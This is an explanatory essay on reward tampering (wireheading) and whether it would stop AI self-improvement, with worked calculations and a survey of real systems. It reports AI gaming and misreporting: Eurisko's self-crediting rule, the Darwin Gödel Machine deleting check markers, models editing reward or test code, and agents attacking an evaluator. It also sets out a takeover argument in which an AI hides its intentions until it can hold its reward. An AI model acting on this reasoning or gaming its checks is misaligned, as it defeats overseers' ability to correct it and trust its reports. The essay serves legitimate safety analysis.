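The attempt to become more capable could backfire if engineers notice it or the AI damages itself during an upgrade. The last column gives the highest chance of losing everything at the outset that the AI should accept in return for the lower h.

Further capability does add something, contrary to the sceptic's claim, but how much depends heavily on the machine's patience. The most impatient machine in the table gains 8 per cent, and should not upgrade if doing so has a one in ten chance of alerting the engineers. The most patient machine should upgrade even if the upgrade is more likely than not to ruin it.

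The calculation also assumes that a machine reduces h by becoming more capable. This is doubtful for some dangers. A machine may be able to guard against fires and power cuts by keeping a few copies of itself in other buildings, which doesn't take great intelligence. The assumption is more plausible for dangers that adapt. If engineers keep building better tools for detecting tampering, or rival AIs keep improving, a wirehead would have to improve too just to keep h from rising.

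### Why tampering might have to wait

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base their version of the reply on the fact that people can often undo tampering. They compare an AI to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish for doing tricks. When the cub grows into a grizzly and realizes it can take the fish, it no longer has a reason to do the tricks.

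An AI is in a harder position than the bear, because people own, power and repair the computer where its reward arrives. If they notice the tampering, they can switch the computer off or restore the original reward. To keep its reward at the maximum permanently, the AI would have to stop them from doing either. It would also need a reliable supply of electricity and spare parts, which could require control over much of the economy. Bengio and his co-authors therefore expect it to wait until it has a workable plan for taking over, hiding its intentions and acquiring power in the meantime.

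Some invented numbers show why the AI might wait. Let γ be 0.99 again, and suppose the AI earns 0.6 per step honestly and needs 5 steps to break in. If engineers would discover the tampering and switch the AI off 10 steps later, tampering now is worth only about 9, compared with 60 for honest work. But if the AI works honestly for 100 steps, becomes capable enough to make the tampering permanent, and only then breaks in, its total is about 73. A longer wait lowers the total but keeps it above that of honest work alone. With a 200-step wait, the total is about 65.

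In this example, early tampering is worth less than honest work because it wouldn't last, so the machine becomes more capable first. The sceptic instead expects the machine to tamper early and then have no reason to improve. Bengio and colleagues include self-improvement, along with self-preservation and gaining power, among the subgoals that would help with almost any goal.

Their account requires the AI to know how its reward reaches it, predict how engineers will respond, and care about rewards far in the future. They acknowledge that an AI that had never tampered during training would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to work out that tampering would succeed, but they add that AI companies are trying to build systems with those skills. An AI with less foresight would probably tamper too soon and get caught, which would stop that AI and warn its developers.

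### Improving in order to tamper

Capability can be useful for tampering even if nobody would notice or interfere. Suppose the engineers have protected the reward well enough that breaking in takes 60 steps, during which the AI earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, this plan is worth about 55. The AI could instead spend 20 steps improving itself, also unrewarded, and then break in in just 5 steps. That plan is worth about 78.

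Honest work at 0.6 per step is worth 60, which is more than tampering without improving but less than improving and then tampering. The AI would therefore wirehead if it could improve itself first, and otherwise would leave its reward alone and keep working.

Improving first is better than attempting the break-in directly whenever it saves more steps than it takes. This holds however impatient the machine is, because both plans get no reward before the break-in and the maximum afterwards. Patience only affects whether either plan is better than honest work. With γ = 0.9, honest work is worth 6 and improving in order to tamper is worth about 0.7, so the machine keeps doing honest work.

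This motive for gaining capability still ends once the AI takes control of its reward, if it has nothing to fear afterwards. But the AI could need to be very capable to take control, because the engineers will presumably make that as hard as they can.

### Rewards with and without a maximum

When the reward has a fixed maximum, perfect security can't raise the value of the captured signal above 1/(1 − γ), so each improvement in security is worth less than the one before. With γ = 0.99, cutting h from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 81 per cent to the value. The next tenfold cut adds 9 per cent, and the one after that less than 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, further security adds little once h is well below 1 − γ, because the machine's discounting already gives the distant future almost no weight.

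Bostrom would answer that the machine has no better use for its resources, so it should pursue even the last fraction of a per cent. He makes the same point about an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made a million, so it keeps counting and inspecting them.

This is right for an agent that can act without risk, but the same reasoning applies to the risks of acting. Upgrading might introduce a fault or expanding might provoke somebody. Once h has fallen to 0.0001, a machine with γ = 0.99 has less than 1 per cent left to gain, and should refuse any project with more than about a 1 per cent chance of ruining it, so it could stop improving out of caution. A machine with γ = 0.999 would accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent at that point, so it would stop later. When each machine stopped would depend on how dangerous its surroundings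 were and how safely it could upgrade itself.

If the reward has no fixed maximum, more capability can bring the machine higher reward as well as security. Scott Alexander's AI, for example, looks for memory to store a larger count. Impatience doesn't remove this incentive. A machine with γ = 0.9 should still give up all reward for 6 steps if this doubles every later reward. Each further doubling is worth as much in proportion, so returns don't diminish. If a machine could double its reward at every step, the total in the formula for V would be infinite for any γ of one half or more, and the formula could no longer rank its plans. AIXI doesn't have this problem because its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

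A reward could also be a physical quantity. An AI might come to value the current through a particular wire because that current always accompanied reward in training. To get the most current in the long run, it should collect as much energy as it can and feed it through the wire slowly, which might require enormous capability. If it cared only about the next moment, it might send one large surge through the wire and destroy itself.

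An AI may be easier to satisfy if its reward is a stored number than if it is a signal on a wire. The usual computer format for fractional numbers includes a code for infinity. An AI that could write this code into its reward would have no larger number to reach, so it would have no further use for memory. Whether an unbounded reward leads to endless growth may therefore depend on how the software stores the reward.

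### Short episodes and modest aims

The sceptic's position is strongest when the machine cares only about the near future. *Superintelligence 12*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, mentions that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to achieve should make long-term investment in infrastructure or intelligence less worthwhile. Suppose an agent counts only the undiscounted rewards in its current 10-step episode. Cutting h from 0.01 to 0.001 then raises the expected value of a captured signal from 9.56 to 9.96, or about 4 per cent. The agent also couldn't benefit from a 20-step programme of self-improvement, because the episode would end first.

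*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* describes a design that deliberately uses this. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximizes its reward for the current episode only, and the episode ends when the operator leaves the room. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then it has received all its rewards for the episode, so power over the outside world is useless to it.

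The paper proves that, after enough experience, an agent of this kind will probably plan without aiming to affect anything outside the room. The proof assumes that an accurate model of the world takes more memory if it makes the agent's reward depend on events outside the room. The design would take far too much computation to run. The paper gives only informal reasons to expect the agent to be safe before it has learned enough.

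Even if the design worked, self-improvement wouldn't necessarily stall. The agent has no long-term reason of its own to become more capable, but the operator could ask it to design a better AI and reward it for a convincing answer before leaving the room. The motive for improvement would then come from people. This could slow progress, because the agent would have an incentive to make the design convincing even if it wasn't correct. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness and risk aversion as ways to prevent tampering, but they have concerns about both.

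A machine could also have modest standards instead of a short horizon. Bostrom considers an AI that stops looking for plans as soon as it finds one with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success. A wirehead built this way might settle for a reasonably safe reward signal. He objects that the first acceptable plan might not be modest, since a plan to take over the world could pass the same test. But a machine that considers simple plans first would usually find a modest one sooner, so his objection shows only that the design is unreliable.

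### Failing to see the danger

A machine that doesn't expect to lose its reward signal has no reason to protect it, even if it is very patient. AIXI is overconfident that it will keep its signal. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. AIXI therefore can't learn from its own death, though it can learn from almost anything else that happens to it.

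Suppose an agent initially thinks its surroundings are equally likely to be safe or to carry a 1 per cent chance of killing it at every step. Each step it survives is slight evidence of safety. After 100 steps, it gives the dangerous hypothesis a probability of 27 per cent, and after 500 steps less than 1 per cent, even if the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, approaches zero over time.

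AIXI may still believe that other actions would kill it. If it has never jumped off a cliff, its survival is no evidence about whether jumping is safe. It would then avoid such dangers but neglect those it had survived by luck. This helps the sceptic only a little, because an AI that knew it was an ordinary machine could look at what happened to others. If it saw engineers switch off similar machines for tampering, it would have good reason to expect the same if it tampered.

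### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, takes Bach's aphorism to mean that hackable rewards are at least a mild safeguard, which research on preventing tampering may remove. Moderate progress in AI safety could therefore be more dangerous than very little, though Manheim calls this the most speculative part of his argument. He adds that a system has to become superintelligent through training, and has to get through every earlier stage without finding an easier way to get its reward.

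The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI that has captured its reward would probably want to protect it, and the surest way to do so would be to control everything that could threaten it. If the AI had no such motive, its builder would probably shut it down and try a different design. Dai also doubted that safety researchers could keep wireheading possible by declining to work on preventing it. Developers want AIs that do something useful, so they will secure any reward channel that their systems exploit, whether or not safety researchers help them.

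The point about developers is harder for Manheim to answer, because developers will try to remove a valve that makes their product worthless, however patient or far-sighted the AI is.

One reply to Dai's first objection was that an AI able to edit itself could make itself certain that it will survive, which would be much easier than taking over the world. Dai answered that the AI would judge this edit by the expectations it had before making it. In the terms used above, falsely believing that h is 0 would leave the real h at 0.01. A machine with γ = 0.99 would calculate that the signal would still be worth about 50 after the edit, so it would gain nothing.

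Another participant compared two ways a robot rewarded for seeing blue might tamper with its reward. It could hold a blue screen in front of its camera, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking the screen away. Or it could change its own program so that the reward calculation returned a large number whatever the camera saw. It would then rate every plan equally and have no reason to protect anything. A robot might do this by accident if it didn't realize the program it was editing was its own.

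This second robot is probably the sceptic's best example of a machine that tampers and then stops. But a patient reward maximizer that understood the edit would avoid it. It would predict that its careless future self would leave h at 0.01, making the signal worth about 50, while a self that could still tell good plans from bad might cut h to 0.001 and make it worth 91. The accident is therefore most likely in machines that understand themselves poorly. These are likely to be early machines, and the sceptic needs tampering to happen early, but developers can also switch off and redesign early machines most easily. And if an AI had first written a second program to keep its signal high, that program could keep improving after the original ruined itself.

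### When an agent prefers its own end

The protection argument assumes that being switched off is bad for a wirehead. Martin and his co-authors show that for an agent like AIXI, this depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. A dead agent receives nothing, which AIXI's calculation treats as a reward of 0 at every later step. Death is therefore the worst outcome if the agent's other rewards are positive and the best if they are negative.

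They prove this for a version of AIXI that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, this agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided it has an alternative worth more than 0. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can change them because the value of death stays at 0.

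Subtracting 1 from every reward in the original cost comparison, with γ = 0.99, has the following effect.

| Plan | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on working | 60.0 | −40.0 |
| Tamper for 5 steps, then hold the maximum | 95.1 | −4.9 |
| Cease to exist | 0 | 0 |

With the shifted rewards, the agent would rather cease to exist than tamper, because tampering requires going through 5 steps of negative reward first. If it already controlled its reward signal, it would receive 0 per step, the same as if it were dead. It would then have no reason to resist being switched off, though it would still resist a repair that sent it back to work at −0.4 per step. So even for a perfectly patient planner, part of Bostrom's argument depends on which outcome the designers assign a reward of zero.

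Martin and his co-authors tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire against an intelligence explosion. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself until it was superintelligent. This tripwire relies on the agent's own goal. Other proposed tripwires require designers to specify a condition that the AI must not violate, and a clever AI might find a way around it.

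They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. Their result also depends on death having a value of exactly 0, and a trained system might not represent being switched off this way. The agent might also be unable to reach its off switch at first. Suppose it could do so after 20 steps of improving itself, at −1 per step. That plan has a value of about −18, which is better than the −40 from working forever. An agent that wanted to die would then improve itself first, for the same reason that a reward maximizer improves itself to reach a well-protected reward.

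## What self-improving and reward-trained systems have done so far

The arguments so far concern idealized agents with known objectives. Some real programs have been able to change their own code or influence their own scores, and they help test the sceptic's third premise, that tampering is easier than becoming more capable. In these programs it often was, and in a few cases tampering also stopped improvement until the people running the program noticed and fixed the problem.

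### Eurisko

Doug Lenat's Eurisko is the oldest case and one of the closest to the sceptic's argument. The program searched for new ideas in fields including set theory, chip design and war games. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), it stored each idea as a record with a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. The rules it used to find ideas were records of the same kind, so Eurisko could rate its own rules, alter them and combine them into new ones. Other things being equal, it preferred rules with a higher Worth.

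One of the first rules Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat was excited but couldn't at first see what made the rule so good. He then found that whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the rule did nothing useful.

This was reward tampering, because H59 falsified the records that determined its score. As with GenProg, which deleted its answer file, this doesn't imply a plan to cheat, because Eurisko simply kept the rules that scored well.

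Genuine discoveries took Eurisko far more work. In chip design it found about one interesting device for every 500 plausible candidates, and its searches there took roughly ten thousand hours of computing time. Lenat also let the program edit its own main control code, hoping for useful changes, but he reports that the edits always led to bugs. Eurisko had more success changing smaller pieces of itself. It sometimes sped up its code by replacing one equality test with a faster one, although most such replacements were mistakes. After a failed attempt to generalize one of its rules, it also created a new rule against making that sort of change.

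So the third premise was true of Eurisko, for the reason the sceptic gives. The program had access to its own workings, and using that access to raise a score was much easier than using it to improve the program.

Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's description of a second failure, which is more like the stall that the sceptic predicts. Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules of judgement so that "making no errors at all" counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could meet that standard by doing nothing. The hedonistic agent described earlier does much the same when it replaces its utility function with one that is always satisfied.

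Eurisko could not foresee that Lenat would restart it, so these nights are not evidence against Bostrom's claim that a wirehead would protect its reward. They do show that a program can stop improving even when it isn't intelligent enough to predict what might happen next.

Lenat found it hard to prevent tricks like H59's, because Eurisko's rules could reach all of its code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Another faulty rule, which called for eliminating every rule the program had created, needed no repair because it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

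Eurisko still designed a fleet that won the 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

Eurisko had a lot of help from Lenat in achieving these results. He had entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. Johnson says the program fought about 10,000 simulated battles over several weeks, while Lenat read the results each morning, encouraged the most promising ideas and weeded out mistakes. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought that neither could have won without the other. Nobody knows what Eurisko would have done if he had left it alone for a month, but the nights it spent switched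 off suggest that it might have stopped as early as the first night.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, mentioned earlier, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Proofs of this kind are almost never available for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run software. One round goes as follows:

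1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive began with one simple agent that had a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Agents could change their tools and their way of working, but not their underlying language model, the archive or how the system picked agents.

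After 80 rounds, the best agents were much better than the first one. Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on the benchmarks SWE-bench, which requires fixing problems in real software projects, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
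| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0 | 59.5 |

The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 per cent of the tasks used in the search but only 30.7 per cent of the full set, so part of its apparent gain came from picking the agent that happened to do best on a small sample. Most of the gain was real, since an agent evolved on SWE-bench, without any Polyglot tasks, did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved for it. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well to SWE-bench.

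The improvements also seem to have made further improvements easier. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, instead of having each agent change itself, the gains tapered off quickly. This is modest evidence for the kind of feedback that an intelligence explosion needs, and the self-modifying agents did not stall as the sceptic expects. But a run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the language model limited how good the agents could become.

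The same system also cheated in a separate experiment. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result as ordinary text. For example, it might report that a set of tests had passed when it hadn't run them. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that did this less, and scored them with an automatic check. Some agents learned to detect and resolve the problem, but another scored well without solving it. According to Sakana AI, where several of the researchers worked, the system removed the markers that the check used to recognize fabricated tool calls, although its instructions forbade this.

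The agent's change was reward tampering because it altered what the scoring process could detect. The researchers could trace the change because the archive records every agent's ancestry and code.

Only one of the two experiments led to tampering, and a likely explanation is that only in that one could the agent alter part of the scoring process. A difference in intelligence doesn't explain it, because the two experiments used much the same agents and methods. To score well on a coding task, an agent's program had to pass tests that the agent didn't control. The check for fabricated tool calls relied on markers that came from the agent's own code, and deleting a marker was easier than stopping the language model from fabricating calls. If this is right, the third premise holds for self-improving systems only when they can alter part of the scoring process, and developers have some control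 over that.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a whole line of agents is, not only by individual agents' scores, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and that this led to gains in more than one field. These results count against the claim that self-improving systems will stall, but they don't test what a system does when it can edit its own score, which is the case that matters most to the sceptic.

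In 2025, Sakana AI had a similar problem with another system, the AI CUDA Engineer, which rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them run faster. The company announced large speed-ups, but some were false because the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let certain programs skip the correctness check. This was specification gaming, because the system could alter only the programs it submitted and left the evaluation code unchanged. Outside users discovered the problem, and the company then made the evaluation stricter. If nobody had noticed, the search would have kept favouring programs that used the flaw over programs that were merely fast.

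### Models trained on their own judgements

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually comes from something outside the model, such as a list of correct answers. These lists are expensive to make, and for some problems nobody knows the answers, so researchers have tried letting a model supply its own reward. This gives the model far more influence over its score than usual.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a simple form of this. A language model attempted each mathematics problem 32 times, and the training program treated the most common answer as correct. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it agreed with that answer and 0 if it didn't. The method can work because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

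Suppose 14 of the 32 attempts give the right answer and the rest give a variety of wrong ones. The average reward is 14/32, or about 0.44. The model can raise this average by getting more attempts right, or by agreeing with itself more often, whether or not it is right. If all 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, the average reward is 1. The simplest way to achieve this on every problem is to ignore the problems and always give the same answer.

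The model got better at mathematics at first, and its best scores on separate tests were about twice its scores before training. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it improved for 400 to 600 steps, and then its accuracy collapsed just as its reward rose sharply. By the end, it was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. The model trained with correct answers kept improving slowly.

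This is a fairly direct test of the third premise. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that this reward should be expected to cause such a collapse, especially when agreeing is easier than learning to solve the problems. They also suspected that harder problems would cause it sooner, so they trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO. This delayed the collapse considerably, and the model's results were comparable to those from training on the whole set with correct answers. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a quick improvement was worth more than tampering only if honest work could then earn the maximum.

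Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that plain majority voting led to a sharp decline in all three of the models compared, while its own method, which adds rephrased versions of the problems, remained stable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a mathematical reason, which is that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem towards 1. If a model gives a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right one 35 per cent, training will tend to remove the right one.

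A model may still be able to solve a problem after it has stopped giving the correct answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that had trained on science questions for 846 steps with a majority-vote reward. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. It received full reward both times because it had also answered 0 in all its other attempts at each question.

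This result supports the sceptic, because the model's ability served no purpose. But reward may not have been the model's goal. As Turner points out, reward can shape a network without becoming its goal, and the training program would have reinforced answering 0 whatever the model was aiming at. The model also didn't interfere with the voting, which continued to count answers correctly. So it gamed its specification rather than wireheading, though it stopped making progress just as a wirehead would.

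The mathematics of training explains why progress can stop at that point. Shafayat and colleagues used a version of the policy gradient rule that subtracts the average reward r̄ from each attempt's reward r:

change in θ = α × (r − r̄) × ∇ log π(a | s)

When 14 of 32 attempts agree, r̄ is 0.44. Each of those 14 has a weight of 0.56 and becomes more likely, while each of the other 18 has a weight of −0.44 and becomes less likely. When all 32 agree, r and r̄ are both 1, so r − r̄ is 0 for every attempt and the reward no longer changes the network.

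Something close to this happened when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 problems of a mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose a little, then levelled off as its reward approached the maximum. It settled on an answer to nearly every problem, but without a stream of new problems it was not pushed towards giving the same answer to all of them, and its accuracy stayed high.

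The sceptic's fourth premise, that capability adds nothing once the reward is at its maximum, therefore has a literal counterpart in this kind of training. This doesn't depend on cheating, since a model that honestly solved every problem would also stop learning from them, and its developers would have to find harder ones.

The researchers had several ways to prevent the collapse. One was to hold back 1 per cent of the problems, with correct answers, and stop training when the model's accuracy on them began to fall. Another was to have the original model vote once on all the problems and use those votes as fixed labels. The fixed labels made training much more stable and worked about as well as the changing votes had at their best. Like Lenat's solution, this method puts the standard of success where the process of improvement can't change it. But the labels can't become more accurate as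 the model does.

Researchers still dispute how much these models learn from their own votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) says it is unsettled when training without correct answers works. It cites evidence that some gains come from test problems that leaked into a model's earlier training, or from rewards unrelated to whether an answer is right. Self-judged training may therefore have produced less improvement, and more collapse, than the early results suggested.

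A model that grades its own work has more control over its reward than one trained by majority voting, which gives only indirect control. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) points out that developers increasingly use models to judge their own outputs, which gives the models potential control over their reward signals. Wireheading could be harder to see in a language model than in a simple simulation like AIXIjs, where an observer can watch an agent walk to the square where it wireheads. A language model might only learn phrases that raise its grade. The study found that models whose own grades determined their reward gave themselves higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

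### Models that could edit their reward code

Unlike the self-judging models, the model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) had access to a file containing its reward function. Carson Denison and his colleagues at Anthropic first trained it on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery of the user's opinions and progressing to more serious deception. They then gave it a task in which it could see and edit the code that calculated its reward.

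The model that had been through the series edited its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent. A similar model that hadn't been through the series never did so in 100,000 trials. The most worrying result at the time was that the first model did this at all, because nobody had trained it to edit its reward.

For the argument about self-improvement, it matters more that the figure was so low. Tampering was about as easy as it could be, since the model only had to change a few characters in a file it could already open. A competent reward maximizer that understood this would have tampered nearly every time. So either raising the number was not a strong goal for the model, or the model seldom considered changing it. Either way, ease alone was not enough to produce tampering, and the first premise failed even though the third was true.

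The models in that study are now old, and later ones have cheated much more readily in some settings. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, reported in 2025 that recent models had modified test or scoring code and copied reference answers while working on software and AI research tasks. The tasks were different from Denison's, so we can't calculate how much the rate had increased, but the new cases weaken any argument that relies on his low figure. A model that alters a test to pass one task still goes on to the next as usual, so these cases don't show models that tamper and then stop working.

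### Cheating and AI-led research in 2026

By 2026, cheating was common enough to make progress hard to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR doesn't consider either figure robust.

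Even 11.3 hours is well above METR's estimates for the best models of a year earlier. Capability and cheating have therefore increased together, which the simplest version of the sceptic's argument doesn't predict. But the people who train these models change the tasks and tests when they find a loophole. If they had stopped, later training might have made the models better at little except cheating.

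Cheating can require a great deal of capability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to get the evaluation's answers or learn how it scored agents. An agent that puts this much effort into a score has a use for greater ability, which is consistent with the reply about protected rewards. The incident is not an example of a machine losing interest in everything else after securing its reward.

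The most relevant evidence on self-improvement comes from companies that use AI to develop AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, so an independent assessment might differ. The company also checked whether development had sped up and found no sustained doubling of its pace.

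If the figures are roughly right, AI systems are doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and any reward tampering hasn't been widespread enough to stop that work. Engineers assign the work, so it doesn't depend on the AI having a motive to improve.

The absence of a sustained doubling doesn't help the sceptic much either, because wireheading is only one of many things that could keep progress from accelerating. Good ideas may be getting harder to find, as Thorstad argues, experiments may have to wait for computer time, or people may need time to check what the AI has done. A slow pace would support the wireheading argument only if it came from systems that could have improved AI further but put their effort into their own scores instead.

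### What happens without repairs

People supervised all of these systems and often repaired them. That could determine whether a program looked like a success or a failure. Suppose that in each round of self-improvement there is a 2 per cent chance that a program finds a way to get a high score without working, and that it then stays in that state. If nobody intervenes, the chance that it is still improving after 80 rounds is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20 per cent. If somebody restores it each morning, it loses only a few nights' work.

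The real rate of tampering is unknown, and published work isn't a good guide. Researchers are less likely to write up a self-improving program that got stuck in its first week than one that doubled its score, which would make tampering look rarer than it is. But people also like to retell good stories about cheating machines, which would make it look more common. Eurisko's rule H59, for example, has had far more attention than the many rules the program discarded for ordinary reasons.

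Some designs might continue to improve without repairs. The Darwin Gödel Machine permanently keeps every agent that qualifies for its archive, and each always has some chance of being the next parent. One agent that tampered with its score couldn't end the search, because the system could still return to an ancestor that hadn't tampered and continue from there. The sceptic's argument requires every line of machines to stall, and an archive makes that less likely.

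It isn't a complete answer, because the system also favours agents with high scores. An agent that had faked a perfect score would be a likely parent, and its descendants would probably inherit the trick. The preference for agents with few descendants would only partly limit this, since each new descendant would start with a high score and no descendants of its own. After enough rounds, most of the archive could consist of agents that were good at faking. Lines that didn't fake their scores would survive but get less and less of the computing time, so improvement would slow without stopping completely.

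The most reliable remedy in these cases was to keep the standard of success out of the system's reach. Lenat did this with protected code, and Shafayat and colleagues with fixed labels. It worked because neither Eurisko nor a model in training had any way to tamper with that standard. The 2026 evidence is less reassuring, because some current models work hard and skillfully to get at answers or scoring processes that their developers meant to keep from them. With such models, a barrier alone no longer prevents tampering, and it may give a system that seeks a high score another reason to become more capable.

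## Wireheading as an explanation for silent civilizations

The self-improving programs described so far ran for weeks or months, usually with people on hand to repair them. Some people look for evidence on a much larger scale by extending Bach's Lebowski theorem to alien civilizations. They suggest that we see none because every advanced civilization, or the AI it builds, ends up wireheading instead of spreading through space.

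Some writers propose wireheading as a solution to the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in the 1950s, as the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio recount in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. People disagree about exactly what he meant, but the usual reading is that a civilization could have reached every part of the Galaxy in much less time than the Galaxy has existed, yet we see no sign of one. Ivliev (2026) estimates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy in about 10 million years, or a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. The probe's kinetic energy would be 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre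 of space near the Earth in nine hours.

### Societies that choose artificial reward

The idea that a whole society might give itself up to artificial pleasure predates Olds's rat experiments. The Conversation traces it to the novelist Olaf Stapledon, who in the 1930s described a civilization that collapses because of skullcaps that produce illusory ecstasies by stimulating the brain directly. In 1964 Stanisław Lem compared Olds's rats with modern consumers and their cinema, pornography and Disneyland. He conjectured that technological civilizations might become "encysted" in simulated pleasures they had created. Lem suggested that this could be why telescopes have found no other civilizations, since exploring space is harder and riskier than enjoying a good simulation.

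The molecular biologist Gunther Stent took the idea to a 1971 conference on extraterrestrial civilizations at Byurakan in Armenia. The conference covered subjects from the origin of life to the search for signals, according to Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory's *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. Stent suggested that civilizations turn inward to meditation and intoxication instead of expanding. He had Olds's experiments and the hippies in mind, and expected the change to come through a "global hegemony of beat attitudes".

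The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller added a mechanism. Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Evolved minds don't pursue reproductive success directly. They pursue cues that used to go with it, such as tasty food and attractive mates.
2. Technology can supply these cues without the substance, and usually more cheaply. Watching *Friends* takes less effort than having friends, and filming *Star Wars* is much easier than colonizing the Galaxy.
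3. Such technology improves faster than people's resistance to it.
4. So most intelligent species spend more and more on their pleasures and less on their children, and gradually die out.

Miller calls this the "Great Temptation". His second step resembles the sceptic's premise that tampering is easier than becoming more capable, with the cues in place of the reward signal. But "wireheading" fits what he describes only loosely, because someone who plays computer games all day still has to eat and still wants things the game can't supply.

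His evidence is also thin. He points out that the companies receiving the most patents in 2005 were mostly electronics firms like IBM and Sony rather than Boeing, and takes this as a sign that inventors had turned from physical reality to virtual entertainment. But spacecraft need electronics too. The idea also has a long history. Victorian biologists already worried that comfort would turn people into something like parasitic barnacles, which lose their heads after attaching to a host. Stent blamed hippies, Miller blamed the Xbox, and people now blame social media. The Conversation warns that an idea that keeps coming back like this may be a preconception. None of this shows that the idea is wrong, but its long history isn't evidence for it either.

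### Turning inward without losing capability

The futurist John Smart also expects civilizations to turn inward, but for nearly the opposite reason. He presented his "transcension hypothesis" at a Royal Society conference in 2010 (Smart, 2021, *the goodness of the universe*) and published it in 2012 as *The transcension hypothesis*. Messerly (2016), in *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*, words it as the claim that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space". They compute with ever smaller, denser and more efficient arrangements of matter and energy, and eventually reach something like a black hole.

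A civilization of this kind is as silent as a wirehead, but it has become far more capable. If Smart is right, we see an empty sky because intelligence has improved itself almost without limit, which, according to the wireheading argument, won't happen. We can't tell from the silence alone whether civilizations have wireheaded or improved themselves.

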